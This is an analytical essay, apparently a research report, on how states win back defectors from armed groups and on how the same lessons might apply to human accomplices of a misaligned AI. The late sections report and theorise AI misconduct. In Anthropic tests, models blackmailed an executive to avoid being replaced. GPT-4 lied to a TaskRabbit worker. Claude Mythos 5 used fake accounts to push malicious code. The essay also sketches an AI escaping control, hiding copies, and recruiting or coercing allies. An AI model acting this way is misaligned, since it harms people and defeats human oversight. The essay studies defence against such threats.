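Nigeria offers rehabilitation to people who leave Boko Haram, the jihadist group that has fought in the north-east since 2009. The federal government has run Operation Safe Corridor since 2016 for those it considers low-risk, and Borno State later developed its own system. People who surrender go through screening, training and religious instruction before they return to civilian life. Africanews (2026) reports that 720 people graduated in Borno's capital in June 2026, bringing the state's total to 9,680.

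The number of committed fighters these programmes have attracted is unclear. Trust Radio's *20,815 Boko Haram fighters surrendered in 5 years* (2026) gives an army count of 152,864 people who have surrendered since 2021, but most were fighters' relatives. ADF Magazine, citing the armed forces, reports that more than 300,000 people surrendered between 2016 and 2025 and calls them all insurgents. Many people also surrendered after May 2021, when the Boko Haram leader Abubakar Shekau died fighting a rival jihadist faction. His followers needed somewhere to go, and might have left in large numbers even for a less generous offer.

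How the authorities treat defectors seems to affect how many others defect. GPPi, a research institute in Berlin, studied Borno's system and concluded that humane treatment with less emphasis on security brings in more people (GPPi 2025). The International Crisis Group warned in 2021 that problems in the federal programme were probably deterring defectors. The army screened them for months at Giwa Barracks, a detention centre where human rights groups had documented overcrowding, beatings and a lack of food, which made the amnesty hard to distinguish from a prison sentence. Former detainees told the International Crisis Group that conditions later improved.

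### Reoffending in Colombia

ADF Magazine mentions reports that some Nigerian graduates have rejoined armed groups, but gives no rate. Colombia has better records, because the government kept track of many of the more than 30,000 paramilitaries who gave up their weapons between 2003 and 2006. Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian research group, estimated in 2014 that about a quarter of the country's former fighters had gone back to crime. The real figure may be higher, since the police do not learn of every offence.

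Oliver Kaplan and Enzo Nussio (2018) combined a survey of former fighters from several Colombian groups with police records. People were more likely to reoffend if they had weak family ties, little education or antisocial personality traits, or if criminal groups operated nearby. Sarah Daly, Laura Paler and Cyrus Samii (2020) found that continuing ties to former commanders and comrades were among the strongest predictors of reoffending. These are correlations, and the ties may not cause the reoffending, since someone who already plans to return to crime has a reason to stay in touch with his old commander. The findings still suggest that a fighter who goes home to his family in an area without criminal groups is much less likely to reoffend than one who settles among his former unit.

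### How promises fail

A government can withdraw its promise, and Uganda's law makes this easy. The minister of internal affairs may end the amnesty by order, and may exclude particular people if parliament agrees. In May 2012 the minister, Hilary Onek, let the amnesty lapse. New Vision's *No more amnesty for LRA rebels as law expires* reports that he said it had broken national and international law. Agger reports that the state prosecutor then frightened people who had already received amnesty by asking the amnesty commission for its files on them. IRIN's *Rebel amnesty reinstated in Uganda* (2013) reports that the government restored the offer a year later for everyone except the top LRA commanders.

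The available count does not show the plunge in defections that Agger had predicted without the amnesty. Lancaster and Cakaj (2013) found in *Loosening Kony's Grip* that at least 31 Ugandan fighters, about 15 per cent of the LRA's core force, left between January 2012 and June 2013. That period includes the whole year without amnesty. More might have left if the amnesty had stayed in force, and some who left may not have known it had ended.

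Thomas Kwoyelo's case shows how uncertain the promise of amnesty was for an individual. The LRA abducted him as a child, and he became a mid-level commander. After the army captured him, he applied for amnesty, which the law allows prisoners to do. In 2011 the Constitutional Court ruled that he was entitled to it, according to JURIST's *Uganda appeals court grants ex-LRA rebel amnesty* (2011). The Supreme Court later let his trial go ahead, and in October 2024 a Ugandan court sentenced him to 40 years in prison. ABC News' *Ex-commander of a Ugandan rebel group has been sentenced to 40 years* reports that thousands of other rebels had received amnesty and that officials never explained why he had not.

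A 2005 Colombian law offered paramilitary leaders sentences of no more than eight years if they confessed and stopped offending. In 2008 the government extradited 14 of them to the United States on drug charges, saying they had broken the terms. Even if the government was right, a commander who was still fighting could have concluded that the state would decide for itself when a deal had ended.

As Kony's case had shown, a national amnesty does not bind international courts, and commanders just below him could not be sure whether they would be prosecuted. When Caesar Acellam, another senior LRA member, came into Ugandan custody in 2012, a United Nations envoy called for his prosecution as a warning to the leadership, according to IRIN (2012). Many of the northern Ugandans whom Agger interviewed wanted Acellam to receive amnesty, and some hoped he would speak to his former comrades on the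 radio. Lancaster and Cakaj urged Uganda to announce which commanders would face trial, so that the others would know they were safe.

The state's forgiveness also does not stop neighbours from taking revenge. Ugandans leaving the LRA in Congo or the Central African Republic had to walk into villages the group had attacked, where people might beat or lynch them. Some waved white flags from the roadside or wrote to village leaders, who usually did not reply. Others looked for civilian clothes or pretended to come from another country.

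LRA commanders exploited all of these dangers. They told fighters that poison on the surrender leaflets would soak through their skin, and that anyone who spoke on the radio died soon afterwards. They also ordered attacks on villages, partly so that the survivors would hate anyone who came out of the bush. Lancaster and Cakaj found that such propaganda worked best when it exaggerated a real danger. Soldiers in Congo had mistreated some defectors, and the Ugandan army had made others fight their former comrades.

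### What makes an offer believable

Living defectors are the best evidence against the claim that defectors die. One former LRA member told Agger he had heard that people who went home survived, and "then I got courage to escape". A single recording cannot prove that the speaker is still alive, so radio stations have reason to bring the same people back repeatedly. Former fighters can also mention things that only a member would know, which makes it harder to dismiss them as actors.

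Relatives can address a fighter's fear of rejection by telling him that the family wants him back, a promise officials cannot make. Religious leaders may also be able to change how the neighbours feel. Graeme Blair, Rebecca Littman and colleagues (2021) played radio messages to people in Maiduguri, the city where Boko Haram began. In the message played to a randomly chosen group, a religious leader announced that he forgave repentant fighters and asked listeners to do the same. This raised support for taking back a former fighter by about 8 to 10 percentage points. The researchers measured what people said straight after the message, and accepting a former fighter as a neighbour for years is harder.

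Fixed rules also help. Before 1993, American officials decided case by case whether to give immunity to a firm that confessed, and about one firm a year applied. After immunity became automatic for the first firm to confess, applications rose to more than one a month. Unlike Kwoyelo, a firm could now learn from its lawyers in advance what would happen if it confessed. This certainty may not explain the whole increase, because the government made other changes at the same time, including protecting employees who cooperated.

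For witnesses against violent groups, a believable offer has to include physical safety. Buscetta lived in the United States under a new name. The Mafia punished another witness, Santino Di Matteo, by kidnapping his young son in 1993 and murdering the boy more than two years later. If a state protects only the witness, the group can still threaten people close to the witness.

### Injustice to victims

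Giovanni Brusca, the man behind that murder, later benefited from leniency himself. He had also set off the bomb that killed Falcone, and he admitted to taking part in more than 100 killings. He cooperated after his arrest and left prison in 2021 after 25 years. Relatives of some victims were outraged. Falcone's sister said the news pained her, but her brother had wanted the leniency law, and the country had to respect it.

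People usually defend such deals by arguing that they save more people than they wrong, since a witness can prevent murders and an amnesty can shorten a war. That argument is strongest when punishment would have been unlikely anyway, because the victims then give up less. People in Uganda also had another reason to forgive, since most LRA members had been captives. A 2011 survey that Agger cites found 98 per cent support in the north for keeping the amnesty. But the people Agger interviewed generally thought that Kony and anyone who had joined by choice should face justice.

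An earlier survey suggests that even this support was conditional. In 2005 the International Center for Transitional Justice and the University of California, Berkeley questioned more than 2,500 people in northern Uganda. About 65 per cent supported amnesty for LRA members, but only 4 per cent thought it should be unconditional. Most wanted recipients to acknowledge what they had done or accept some punishment, but the law required neither.

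People elsewhere have been less forgiving. In 2016 Colombian voters narrowly rejected a peace agreement that would have spared guerrillas prison if they confessed, with 50.2 per cent against. In Nigeria, people in the communities due to receive former Boko Haram fighters are sceptical, according to DW's *Pushback in Nigeria over ex-Boko Haram fighter reintegration* (2026). Someone who chose to commit crimes should therefore not expect the welcome that northern Ugandans were willing to give abducted children.

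Conditions can make an amnesty easier for the public to accept. South Africa gave amnesty for political crimes under apartheid only to people who fully disclosed what they had done, and it refused most applicants. James Gibson (2002) asked South Africans to judge invented cases. They thought an amnesty fairer when the victim's family received compensation, had a chance to speak or heard a sincere apology. But each of these conditions requires more of the offender, and a fighter who would accept a certificate and go home quietly may not be willing to face his victims in public.

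### Encouragement to future offenders

People may commit crimes more readily if they expect a deal afterwards, and Acconcia and colleagues include this in their model. A boss has to pay his men for the risk of prison, so a generous amnesty makes them cheaper to hire, but it also makes them more likely to betray him. Under the model, leniency should increase only up to the point where the added risk of betrayal no longer outweighs the boss's savings on pay. The fall in Mafia murders suggests that Italy did not go far past that point.

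Firms can also abuse leniency that covers several products. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows that firms might form a "sacrificial" cartel in a product of little value, then confess to it to protect a more profitable one. The result is theoretical, but a criminal group could try something similar by letting a minor member confess to a small crime.

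Uganda first offered its amnesty for six months in 2000 and was still extending it in 2026. A deadline is meant to prevent people from relying on an amnesty, but with these extensions, anyone planning a rebellion there could reasonably expect an amnesty too. The law normally denies a second amnesty to people who return to rebellion, except those whom rebels have abducted again or forced to act.

### False witnesses and false defectors

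An offender who can shorten his sentence by naming others has a reason to name the wrong people. After the Mafia killed Borsellino in 1992, a petty criminal, Vincenzo Scarantino, said he had helped to prepare the car bomb, and courts sent several men to prison for life on his word. In 2008 Gaspare Spatuzza, a Mafia killer who had begun cooperating, revealed that he had stolen the car himself. The courts eventually cleared the men, and Scarantino said the police had pressed him to lie. Prosecutors can reduce this danger by relying on a witness only when other evidence supports him and by withdrawing leniency from those who lie.

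Amnesties that ask for no testimony avoid that problem but have others. A fighter can surrender to rest, to spy or to collect the benefits, and then go back. The International Crisis Group also found civilians wrongly placed in Nigeria's Operation Safe Corridor, and urged the authorities to screen them out. Some had fled Boko Haram's territory, and soldiers had mistaken them for members. Treating them as defectors makes a programme look more successful than it is and teaches other civilians that running towards the army is dangerous.

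## Saboteurs recruited by text message and people who act for chatbots

Someone who burns a van for a stranger on the messaging app Telegram can quit more easily than a fighter in the bush, who may need a radio broadcast to learn that he can go home. The saboteur can be home within the hour, no commander guards him, he has no comrades to lose, and he can end the relationship by blocking an account. Ukraine has arrested hundreds of people for jobs like this, allegedly commissioned by Russian intelligence. An AI could send the same messages, so these cases offer the closest human evidence on what still keeps recruits from defecting when they never meet their handlers.

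### One recruit's jobs

In the BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country*, a 17-year-old from eastern Ukraine, whom the article calls Vlad, describes his recruitment. He had joined two Telegram channels and posted that he wanted remote work, and a man calling himself Roman replied within half an hour. Vlad says he was reluctant at first, but he took three jobs.

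| Job | What Roman promised | What Vlad received |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a hidden grenade, which turned out not to be there | Not reported | $30 |
| Set fire to a conscription centre's van and film it | $1,500 | About $100 |
| Plant a bomb in a conscription service van | $2,000, and the rest of the money for the fire | Nothing reported |

For the third job, in July 2025, Vlad travelled 500 miles to Rivne and collected a bomb and a phone from a park. He was to live-stream the van so his handler could set off the bomb when somebody got in. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) had been watching him and stopped the attack. When the BBC met him, he was awaiting trial on terrorism charges and faced up to 12 years in prison.

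The unpaid $1,400 probably did more to keep Vlad working than any feeling about the fire. Unlike a sunk cost, this money could still be paid, so someone who trusted Roman had reason to count it when deciding whether to continue. If Vlad trusted him, the bomb was worth up to $3,400, including the $1,400. But Roman had paid only a fifteenth of what he promised for the fire, and at that rate Vlad could expect about $230. Withholding wages costs a handler nothing and keeps a recruit working for as long as he believes the next promise.

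Vlad told the BBC that he did not support Russia. He said he had thought about the people he might kill, but that "nobody likes conscription officers". The recruiting channels that the BBC saw stir up this dislike of the conscription service, which has faced allegations of brutality and corruption. Disliking conscription officers gives a recruit an excuse for the attack but does not tie him to Russia.

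Roman offered more for each job, which is a simpler explanation for the sequence than the foot-in-the-door effect. That effect seems to be weak when people are paid for the first task. Roman also paid $30 for a grenade that Vlad never found, which may have persuaded Vlad that Roman kept his word.

### How many recruits there are and what they want

The SBU says Russia recruited more than 800 Ukrainians in the two years before the BBC's report, 240 of them minors and some as young as 11. The SBU has an interest in blaming Russia for fires that angry Ukrainians might have set on their own. The BBC could not verify that the Russian state was responsible, and Russia's embassy in London accused Ukraine of using Russian citizens in the same way. But several European governments say they have evidence of Russian agents recruiting young men for arson and vandalism in their countries, and Britain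 has jailed six men over a Russian-ordered fire at a London warehouse.

The SBU's count has since grown to 365 minors recruited between 2024 and 2026, according to InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026). That is 26.4 per cent of all recruits, which implies a total of about 1,380. Prosecutors have charged only 45 minors as Russian recruits since the full-scale invasion began in 2022, and courts have convicted 23 of them. Some of the others may have been too young to charge or been charged with ordinary arson instead, but that is a guess.

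Most recruits seem to have wanted money. Radio Svoboda's *Від «легкого заробітку» до вбивства військових. Як ФСБ вербує підлітків* (2026) cites an analysis by a Ukrainian charity and the prosecutor general's office, in which about 80 per cent had acted for pay. In the Kharkiv region, only one of the minors under investigation had expressed pro-Russian views. Suspects have reason to hide such views from the police, so the true number could be higher. Still, the small sums and job adverts fit the official account.

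Recruits elsewhere in Europe may not know whom they are helping. Journalists posed as a 26-year-old Estonian for OCCRP's *Make a Molotov Cocktail* (2024) and answered an advert on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The recruiter asked whether he had ever killed anyone, offered $10,000 to burn a military vehicle, and told him to practise with a petrol bomb in a forest and send a video. A German security source told the journalists that low-level agents often cannot tell whether they work for a secret service or organised crime. A recruit who does not know whom he works for has no cause to believe in, so neither identity fusion nor a wish to see the cause win can explain why he carries on.

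The handler can manage without the recruit's loyalty. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence research centre, called this kind of recruitment "trash fishing", because few people respond but trying costs almost nothing. But Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that criminals who work for cash are unreliable and that the authorities usually catch them. A recruiter told an undercover BBC reporter, "Finding a reliable person is far more difficult than parting with money."

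### Threats from a stranger

Some handlers do try to stop recruits from leaving. *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage*, an article by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), describes a 15-year-old boy, D, who wanted money for food and clothes. He earned about $10 for posting a job advert on Telegram and about $20 for painting graffiti about Ukraine's president. His handlers then offered him $240 to burn electrical equipment at a railway station, and threatened to harm his father if he refused. D bought firelighters and matches and burned the equipment.

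That threat would have worked as well on a boy who had done no earlier jobs, provided he believed the handlers could reach his father. D's earlier jobs may have helped the handlers by giving them time to learn about his family.

Another 15-year-old, V, agreed to build a bomb for $1,000, and his contact offered $7,000 more if he also installed a camera near a police station. V said he had not wanted to do it and was afraid they would set off the bomb in his hands. Remote detonation lets a handler threaten a recruit's life from another country, much as a rebel commander can in person.

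A 15-year-old girl, M, refused to commit arson. Her handler then asked her to help catch a corrupt police officer, and she put a package in a bin outside a police station. She told IWPR that she thought it held a listening device. It was a bomb, and two officers narrowly escaped injury. If her account is true, the handler did not need to wear down her objection to violence, because he could give her a job that did not seem violent.

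Recruits also give their handlers material for blackmail. In the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia recruits Ukrainian teens for sabotage, Ukraine races to reach them*, Vasyl Bohdan, head of Ukraine's juvenile police, explains that recruiters begin with friendship, move on to easy tasks and then ask for something serious. When teenagers hesitated at that point, recruiters have used what they had already done to blackmail them. Handlers commonly ask for a video of a fire before they pay for it, so recruits have to send them evidence to get their money.

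A handler who has no crime to hold over a recruit can use other secrets. A schoolgirl in the Ternopil region agreed to cooperate when recruiters threatened to publish explicit photos that they had secretly taken from her phone, according to ZMINA's *Almost 50 children told police about attempted recruitment* (2025). Leniency from a court would not have stopped the recruiters from publishing the photos.

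Handlers sometimes undermine their own threats. The SBU warns that handlers tell teenagers they are too young to be punished. This makes it easier to persuade them to commit a first crime, but a teenager who believes it has less to fear when the handler later threatens to report him. He may still dread his family and neighbours learning that he worked for Russia.

Other handlers pretend to be the authorities. According to 24 Kanal's *Российские спецслужбы, выдавая себя за СБУ, заставили подростков совершить диверсии*, in October 2026 the SBU accused Russian agents of posing as SBU officers and blackmailing teenagers into burning a company's lorries. In LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026), Olena Semykina, an adviser to the head of the SBU, describes callers who claim to be from the SBU and ask people, mostly over 70, to track a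 soldier or leave a package under his car. Even after his arrest, one retired soldier could not believe that he had not been working for his own country. Someone in his position has no reason to defect until he learns the truth, and impostors also make it harder to trust a real officer who offers help.

The published cases cannot show how often threats keep recruits working, because they come from people the police caught. One case suggests that a first crime does not always keep everyone involved working. *The young agents of Russia*, an article on the website Justice Info, describes four boys who burned railway equipment in the Chernihiv region and received about $320 between them. Only two of them took part in the second fire, when a railway worker caught them. The other two may have lost their nerve or been busy that night.

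Others continued after their handlers cheated them. Police say a 14-year-old girl in Rivne burned a military car in November 2025 for $1,000 that she never received, then killed a soldier two months later on a handler's instructions. They say she believed she was helping a Russian man she had met on Telegram, who had promised to get her to occupied territory. Her case has gone to court. If the police are right, money does not explain the second crime, and an attachment formed entirely through messages may have been enough to motivate it.

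A recruit also has reason to fear carrying out the task. In March 2025 a bomb killed a 17-year-old in Ivano-Frankivsk, and his 15-year-old friend lost both legs. The SBU says the handlers tracked the boys and detonated the bomb while the boys were carrying it, whereas the IWPR article describes a premature explosion. A recruit who believes the SBU's version has a strong reason to stop, and a debt or threat is unlikely to outweigh it unless he thinks refusing is just as dangerous.

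### Ukraine's response

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) and the police try to reach young people before recruiters do. The SBU's *Burn the FSB-man* describes a campaign named after the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Officers visit schools in every region, and anyone can report an approach through a Telegram chatbot. Semykina says the officers hand out their personal phone numbers because teenagers do not watch the news programmes that adults do. A few days after one such visit in the Ternopil region, a student reported a recruiter. Her report prevented a crime and led the police to identify the recruiter.

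The campaign also addresses people who have already done something. Bohdan tells them that it is never too late to go to the police, even if someone is blackmailing them, and that coming forward counts as a mitigating circumstance.

This promise is much weaker than the protection the law gives someone who has not yet acted. Ukraine's criminal code exempts a citizen from liability for treason if he voluntarily reports his contact with a foreign state and has not acted on its instructions. Once he has carried out a task, he loses that protection and has to rely on the court to reduce his sentence. Treason in wartime carries 15 years or life for an adult. Children become liable for treason at 16 and for sabotage at 14. Younger children face no criminal penalty, though Ukrinform's *No jail for child saboteurs, but parents liable* quotes Bohdan as warning that their parents may.

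Some sentences are much lighter than the maximum. A court in Chernihiv sentenced a 17-year-old to five years for treason after he set fire to a railway relay cabinet, but suspended the sentence with two years' probation. The Security Service of Ukraine's *Following SSU investigation, FSB agents convicted for last year arson attacks* reports 15 years for the organiser of a series of fires and five for an accomplice who cooperated, though only after his arrest. The ten-year difference overstates how much cooperating reduced his sentence, because an organiser would normally receive more anyway.

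A recruit who has committed a crime cannot easily tell whether Bohdan's offer is worth taking. Suppose he expects ten years in prison if the police catch him and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they will. If he waits, he faces six years on average, so he gains by confessing if the court will give him less than that. If he puts the chance of capture at 20 per cent, the court would have to give him less than two years. The SBU stresses in a campaign video that punishment is inevitable. A recruit who believes this has more reason to confess, but only if he has also heard that confessing shortens the sentence. Otherwise he may conclude that confessing would not help him.

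Reports of recruitment attempts have risen quickly. The chatbot opened in late 2024 and had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). By February 2026 the total was over 18,000. Almost 50 minors had told the police about approaches by May 2025, and 74 had by the end of that summer. None of these counts shows how many people had already carried out a task before reporting, so we can't use them to work out how many recruits Bohdan's promise has brought back. The SBU has given awards to teenagers who reported a recruiter, but these teenagers had refused to take part, so they are not examples of defection.

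It is also unclear whether recruitment has fallen. Bohdan said in 2025 that successful recruitment of children had dropped "exponentially". Yet the SBU's count of minors rose from 240 to 365 over roughly the following year, about as fast as before. The two counts may not cover matching periods, and better detection could hide a real decline.

### An AI as the handler

An AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks on its own, could do most of Roman's work. It could answer job seekers, set tasks, check the videos and send cryptocurrency. Hiring people for ordinary errands is easier still. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023, outside testers had it ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and the model replied that it had poor eyesight. The testers helped with some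 of the steps, so the model did not recruit him on its own. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, people list their skills and rates so that AI agents can book them.

A worker who does one errand for a fee has no history with the AI agent that could make it hard to quit, and an agent that can replace him within minutes has little need to keep him. The agent could also split a crime into errands that each look harmless, as M's handler did with a phone camera and a package, though the workers' guilt would depend partly on what they knew. Loyalty would matter more if the agent needed a particular person, such as an official with access to a secure building.

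Blackmail is one way to keep such a person from defecting. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, describes tests in which the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models control of an invented company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs. Across five leading models from five companies, the lowest rate was 79 per cent. Some of the models blackmailed him even when being replaced would not threaten any goal they had been assigned. None of them did so in control runs without a threat of replacement.

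Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few alternatives. Other emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, and Salib expects that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. The models blackmailed less often when they suspected a test. Salib takes this as a sign that they might behave worse in real use, but models that doubt the scenario may be responding to a different question. The percentages date from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then, so they can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026.

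The tests also differ from the blackmail of an ally. Kyle was the model's opponent, he had created the secret himself, and he faced a single demand, for a decision before five o'clock. Using blackmail to keep an ally working for months would be harder, because repeated demands make a blackmailer's promise of silence less believable.

### People who promote chatbot personas

Some people already work for chatbots without pay or threats. In the spring of 2025, users of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model at the time, began reporting that their chatbot had "awakened" as a persona with a name and wishes of its own. An investigator who went through hundreds of Reddit accounts that year found that many of these users then took up a project for the persona. They posted prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, saved records that could be used to restore a persona, started forums,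 or campaigned for AI rights. A few carried messages between two chatbots in an encoding they may not have been able to read.

The evidence consists mostly of public posts, with few transcripts of the conversations behind them. The investigator had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. A search of public posts would miss people who quietly lost interest. It is also hard to tell whose idea a project was, since a chatbot tends to develop whatever its user brings up. Readers of the investigation objected that someone who believes a chatbot can suffer may see helping it as ordinary kindness. Such users may not be victims, but they would still have been acting for an AI.

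Their efforts may have helped bring back GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew on 7 August 2025 and restored within days, after users protested. Some users had described losing it as the death of a friend or a lover, but many others just preferred the old product, and there is no evidence that the model planned the campaign.

Something closer to attachment kept these users involved, along with the sense of importance the chatbot gave them. Fear of punishment could not have, because they had broken no law by posting manifestos. The investigator found that those who stopped had most often caught the chatbot in a lie too blatant to ignore. This fits the theory that a bond weakens when it no longer provides what first attracted the person, although people who have left may prefer to remember being deceived.

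### How people came out of chatbot-led delusions

NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes two men who did more than post. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025 and came to believe that he and the chatbot had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He began calling government authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them. James, of New York state, believed that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. He kept the plan secret so that the company could not stop him.

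Brooks started to doubt when none of the officials responded. He then put the claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which eventually told him they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it admitted that none of it was real. Checking with a second AI might not help someone whose handler was a misaligned AI if other systems were cooperating in the deception.

James was still trying to rescue his chatbot when he read a New York Times article about Brooks and recognised his own experience within a few paragraphs. The article changed his mind about whether ChatGPT was alive, without anyone having to argue with him. He sent it to friends, who answered with sympathy. The radio messages to Ugandan rebels worked similarly, by letting them hear from someone who had been in their position.

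Arguments from relatives seem to have less success. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from an online community for those who had been through such episodes, and found that participants had dismissed the concerns of people around them, including family. One tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the delusion it had fed. Leaving the delusion evidently did not require giving up chatbots, as another participant said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them."

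Shame made the aftermath worse. Brooks had suicidal thoughts and called the episode the most traumatic of his life. People interviewed by Yang and colleagues used phrases such as "Stupid" and "I was just wrong". Someone who expects to feel this way has a reason to put off admitting the mistake, especially after telling officials or friends about the discovery. But the accounts describe shame mainly after people had stopped believing, so they are weak evidence that shame kept anyone involved.

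Brooks and James now help run the Human Line, a support group of about 200 people who have had such episodes or have relatives who did. Members say talking to others relieves the shame and isolation. James values the disagreement, which he never got from ChatGPT. Some newcomers still speak of their chatbot with reverence, which upsets members who have lost a relative to one. The group has no way to reach people who do not want to leave. Dex, one of its founders, joined hoping to win back his wife, who believed she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He has given up, and they are divorcing.

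Both sets of evidence come largely from people who got out and were willing to talk about it, so they cannot show how many stay. Most saboteurs also have more to lose by speaking out. Brooks, who had done nothing worse than bother some officials, could give his story to a newspaper under his own name, but an arsonist who warned others that way would be confessing to a crime.

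## Winning back people who have committed crimes for a misaligned AI

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for amnesty or leniency for the human accomplices of a misaligned AI. The closest work deals with the AI itself or with people it has not yet recruited. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) explains how governments might respond once an AI has escaped human control, and concentrates on the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies the AI would depend on. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) covers how an AI could persuade people to weaken the controls on it, and mostly discusses ways to prevent or detect this. Anyone designing an offer to an AI's allies would have to draw on experience with human-led causes, which may not apply where an AI handler differs from a human one.

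Gruetzemacher's account gives a strong reason to want these people back. Authorities might contain a hostile AI by shutting down networks or power, but the AI could return if they restored either before finding every copy. It might have hidden pieces of itself on ordinary household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts it when the restrictions end. Somebody who had rented storage for the AI or given it passwords could shorten the search. Letting an arsonist go free seems a small concession compared with another week without a working network. Such people may also become more important as technical security improves, because an AI that cannot break into a system has to persuade someone to let it in.

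### Reasons they might be harder to win back

A human handler usually has proof of only some of what a recruit has done. An AI could keep every message, payment and video, and pick out whatever would most harm a particular person. The same record might contain the ally's best defence, since it would show any lies or threats the AI had used on him, but the AI would decide which parts anyone saw. It could also add forgeries, so an ally might fear prosecution for things he never did. But forging evidence also makes real evidence easier to deny. Once people expect fakes, a courier can claim that a genuine video of him burning a van is one of them.

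An AI could also talk to each ally all day. With access to his phone, it could notice that his replies had become shorter or that he had looked up a lawyer, and try to reassure or frighten him before he acted. Outside information helped two men out of their ChatGPT delusions, so an AI that wanted to keep its allies would have reason to keep them away from other sources. Long contact might also make an ally feel real attachment to the AI. Levy and colleagues surveyed eight researchers about a scenario in which an AI wins over a security engineer, who then smuggles out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Some thought an emotional bond could be quite effective here, while others did not.

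A human blackmailer's time limits how many victims he can manage. An AI running many copies of itself could threaten thousands of people at once, each over a different secret.

An AI that hopes to take power can also promise its allies that no court will ever try them. In the model of when an ally leaves, this promise lowers his chance of punishment if he stays. Take again an arsonist who faces a penalty of 10, with an 80 per cent chance of suffering it if he leaves, or if he stays and the AI loses. If he thinks the AI has a one-in-four chance of winning, his chance of punishment if he stays is 60 per cent, so leaving adds 2 to his expected penalty. If he thinks it has a three-in-four chance, his chance of punishment if he stays is 20 per cent, and leaving adds 6. An AI therefore has a reason to exaggerate its chance of winning, and an ally who gets his news from it may have no way to check.

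### Reasons they might be easier to win back

Many of an AI's recruits would work alone, with no comrades to keep them loyal, but an AI can invent comrades. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, according to Levy and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It submitted the code from one false account, endorsed it from a second, and sent emails pressing the person in charge to accept it, which he did not do. A recruit might likewise belong to a chat group of twenty fellow believers and be the only human in it. While he believed the others were real, they could keep him loyal as real friends would, but if he learned the truth, he might lose the whole group at once.

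A large share of these people could truthfully say that the AI had deceived them. The young man who escaped from the Lord's Resistance Army drew strength from not having joined by choice, and someone who thought he was working for a delivery firm could give a similar account. He can regret what he did without having to defend the AI, and his neighbours may find it easier to forgive him. A person who knew his handler was an AI and wanted it to rule cannot say he was deceived in this way, and someone who planned his own coup without realising that the AI meant to take it over can say so only in part.

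An ally also has little reason to trust the AI's promises about what he will get after it takes power. No court could enforce them then, and the AI might no longer need him. Suppose it offers him a position worth 8 to him if it wins, and he thinks it has an even chance of winning. The offer is worth 4 if he fully trusts the AI, but only 1 if he thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it will keep its word. I think this is the best argument officials could put to an ally who helps for what he hopes to gain, because they would not have to persuade him that he had done wrong. Its weakness is that an AI in control of a country could look after a few thousand people using almost none of its resources, and might do so if it wanted other people to believe its promises.

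An AI can threaten many people at once, but the more people it threatens, the harder it is to keep them all quiet. If it has 500 recruits and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of going to the police in a given month, the chance that none of them goes that month is less than 1 per cent. But a recruit who does go may know only about a single parcel.

### The four kinds of ally before and after the AI secures power

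Here, an AI has secured power when the police and courts can no longer act against it. It might still need human workers for years afterward.

| Kind of ally | Lock that probably matters most before | Lock that probably matters most afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Fear of prosecution, once he learns the truth | Fear of revenge from people he has harmed |
| Paid | Fear of prosecution | Fear of what will happen to him if the AI loses |
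| Coerced | Blackmail over what he has already done | None based on his past, since the AI can punish him simply for leaving |
| Convinced | A belief that the cause justified his crimes, often with identity fusion | The need to believe that his sacrifices were worth it |

Before the AI secures power, an unwitting ally helps it only because he misunderstands what he is doing, so telling him the truth may be enough to win him back if he is also promised that he will not go to prison. Without that promise, the truth gives him a reason to hide. A paid ally is in much the same position, except that he often suspected something and has a weaker claim to sympathy. He might stop working when the money stops, but he will not give evidence without a deal. Leniency removes only part of the danger for a coerced ally, who may fear harm to his father or the release of a private photograph more than prosecution.

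The convinced ally is the hardest of the four to win back at this stage. An offer of immunity means little to someone who thinks he has done nothing wrong, and a threat of prison may confirm his view of the state. Evidence that the AI has lied to him might be more persuasive, as it was for many of the people who gave up their chatbot personas.

Once the AI has won, its allies' crimes can keep them loyal mainly because they fear punishment if it later loses power, much as SS doctors feared Germany's defeat during the war. An amnesty from the AI's opponents would then work differently, by removing a reason to fight for the AI's survival. Blackmail over old crimes would lose most of its force, but the AI would not need it if it controlled the police.

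The convinced ally could be easier to reach after the AI wins, because he can then compare what it promised with what it does. If it treats people badly, he may feel betrayed, like the Hamas member who became an informer after seeing his leaders torture their own men. Or he may keep defending it, because admitting the truth would mean that he had hurt people for nothing. It is unclear which reaction is more common among people who have committed serious crimes.

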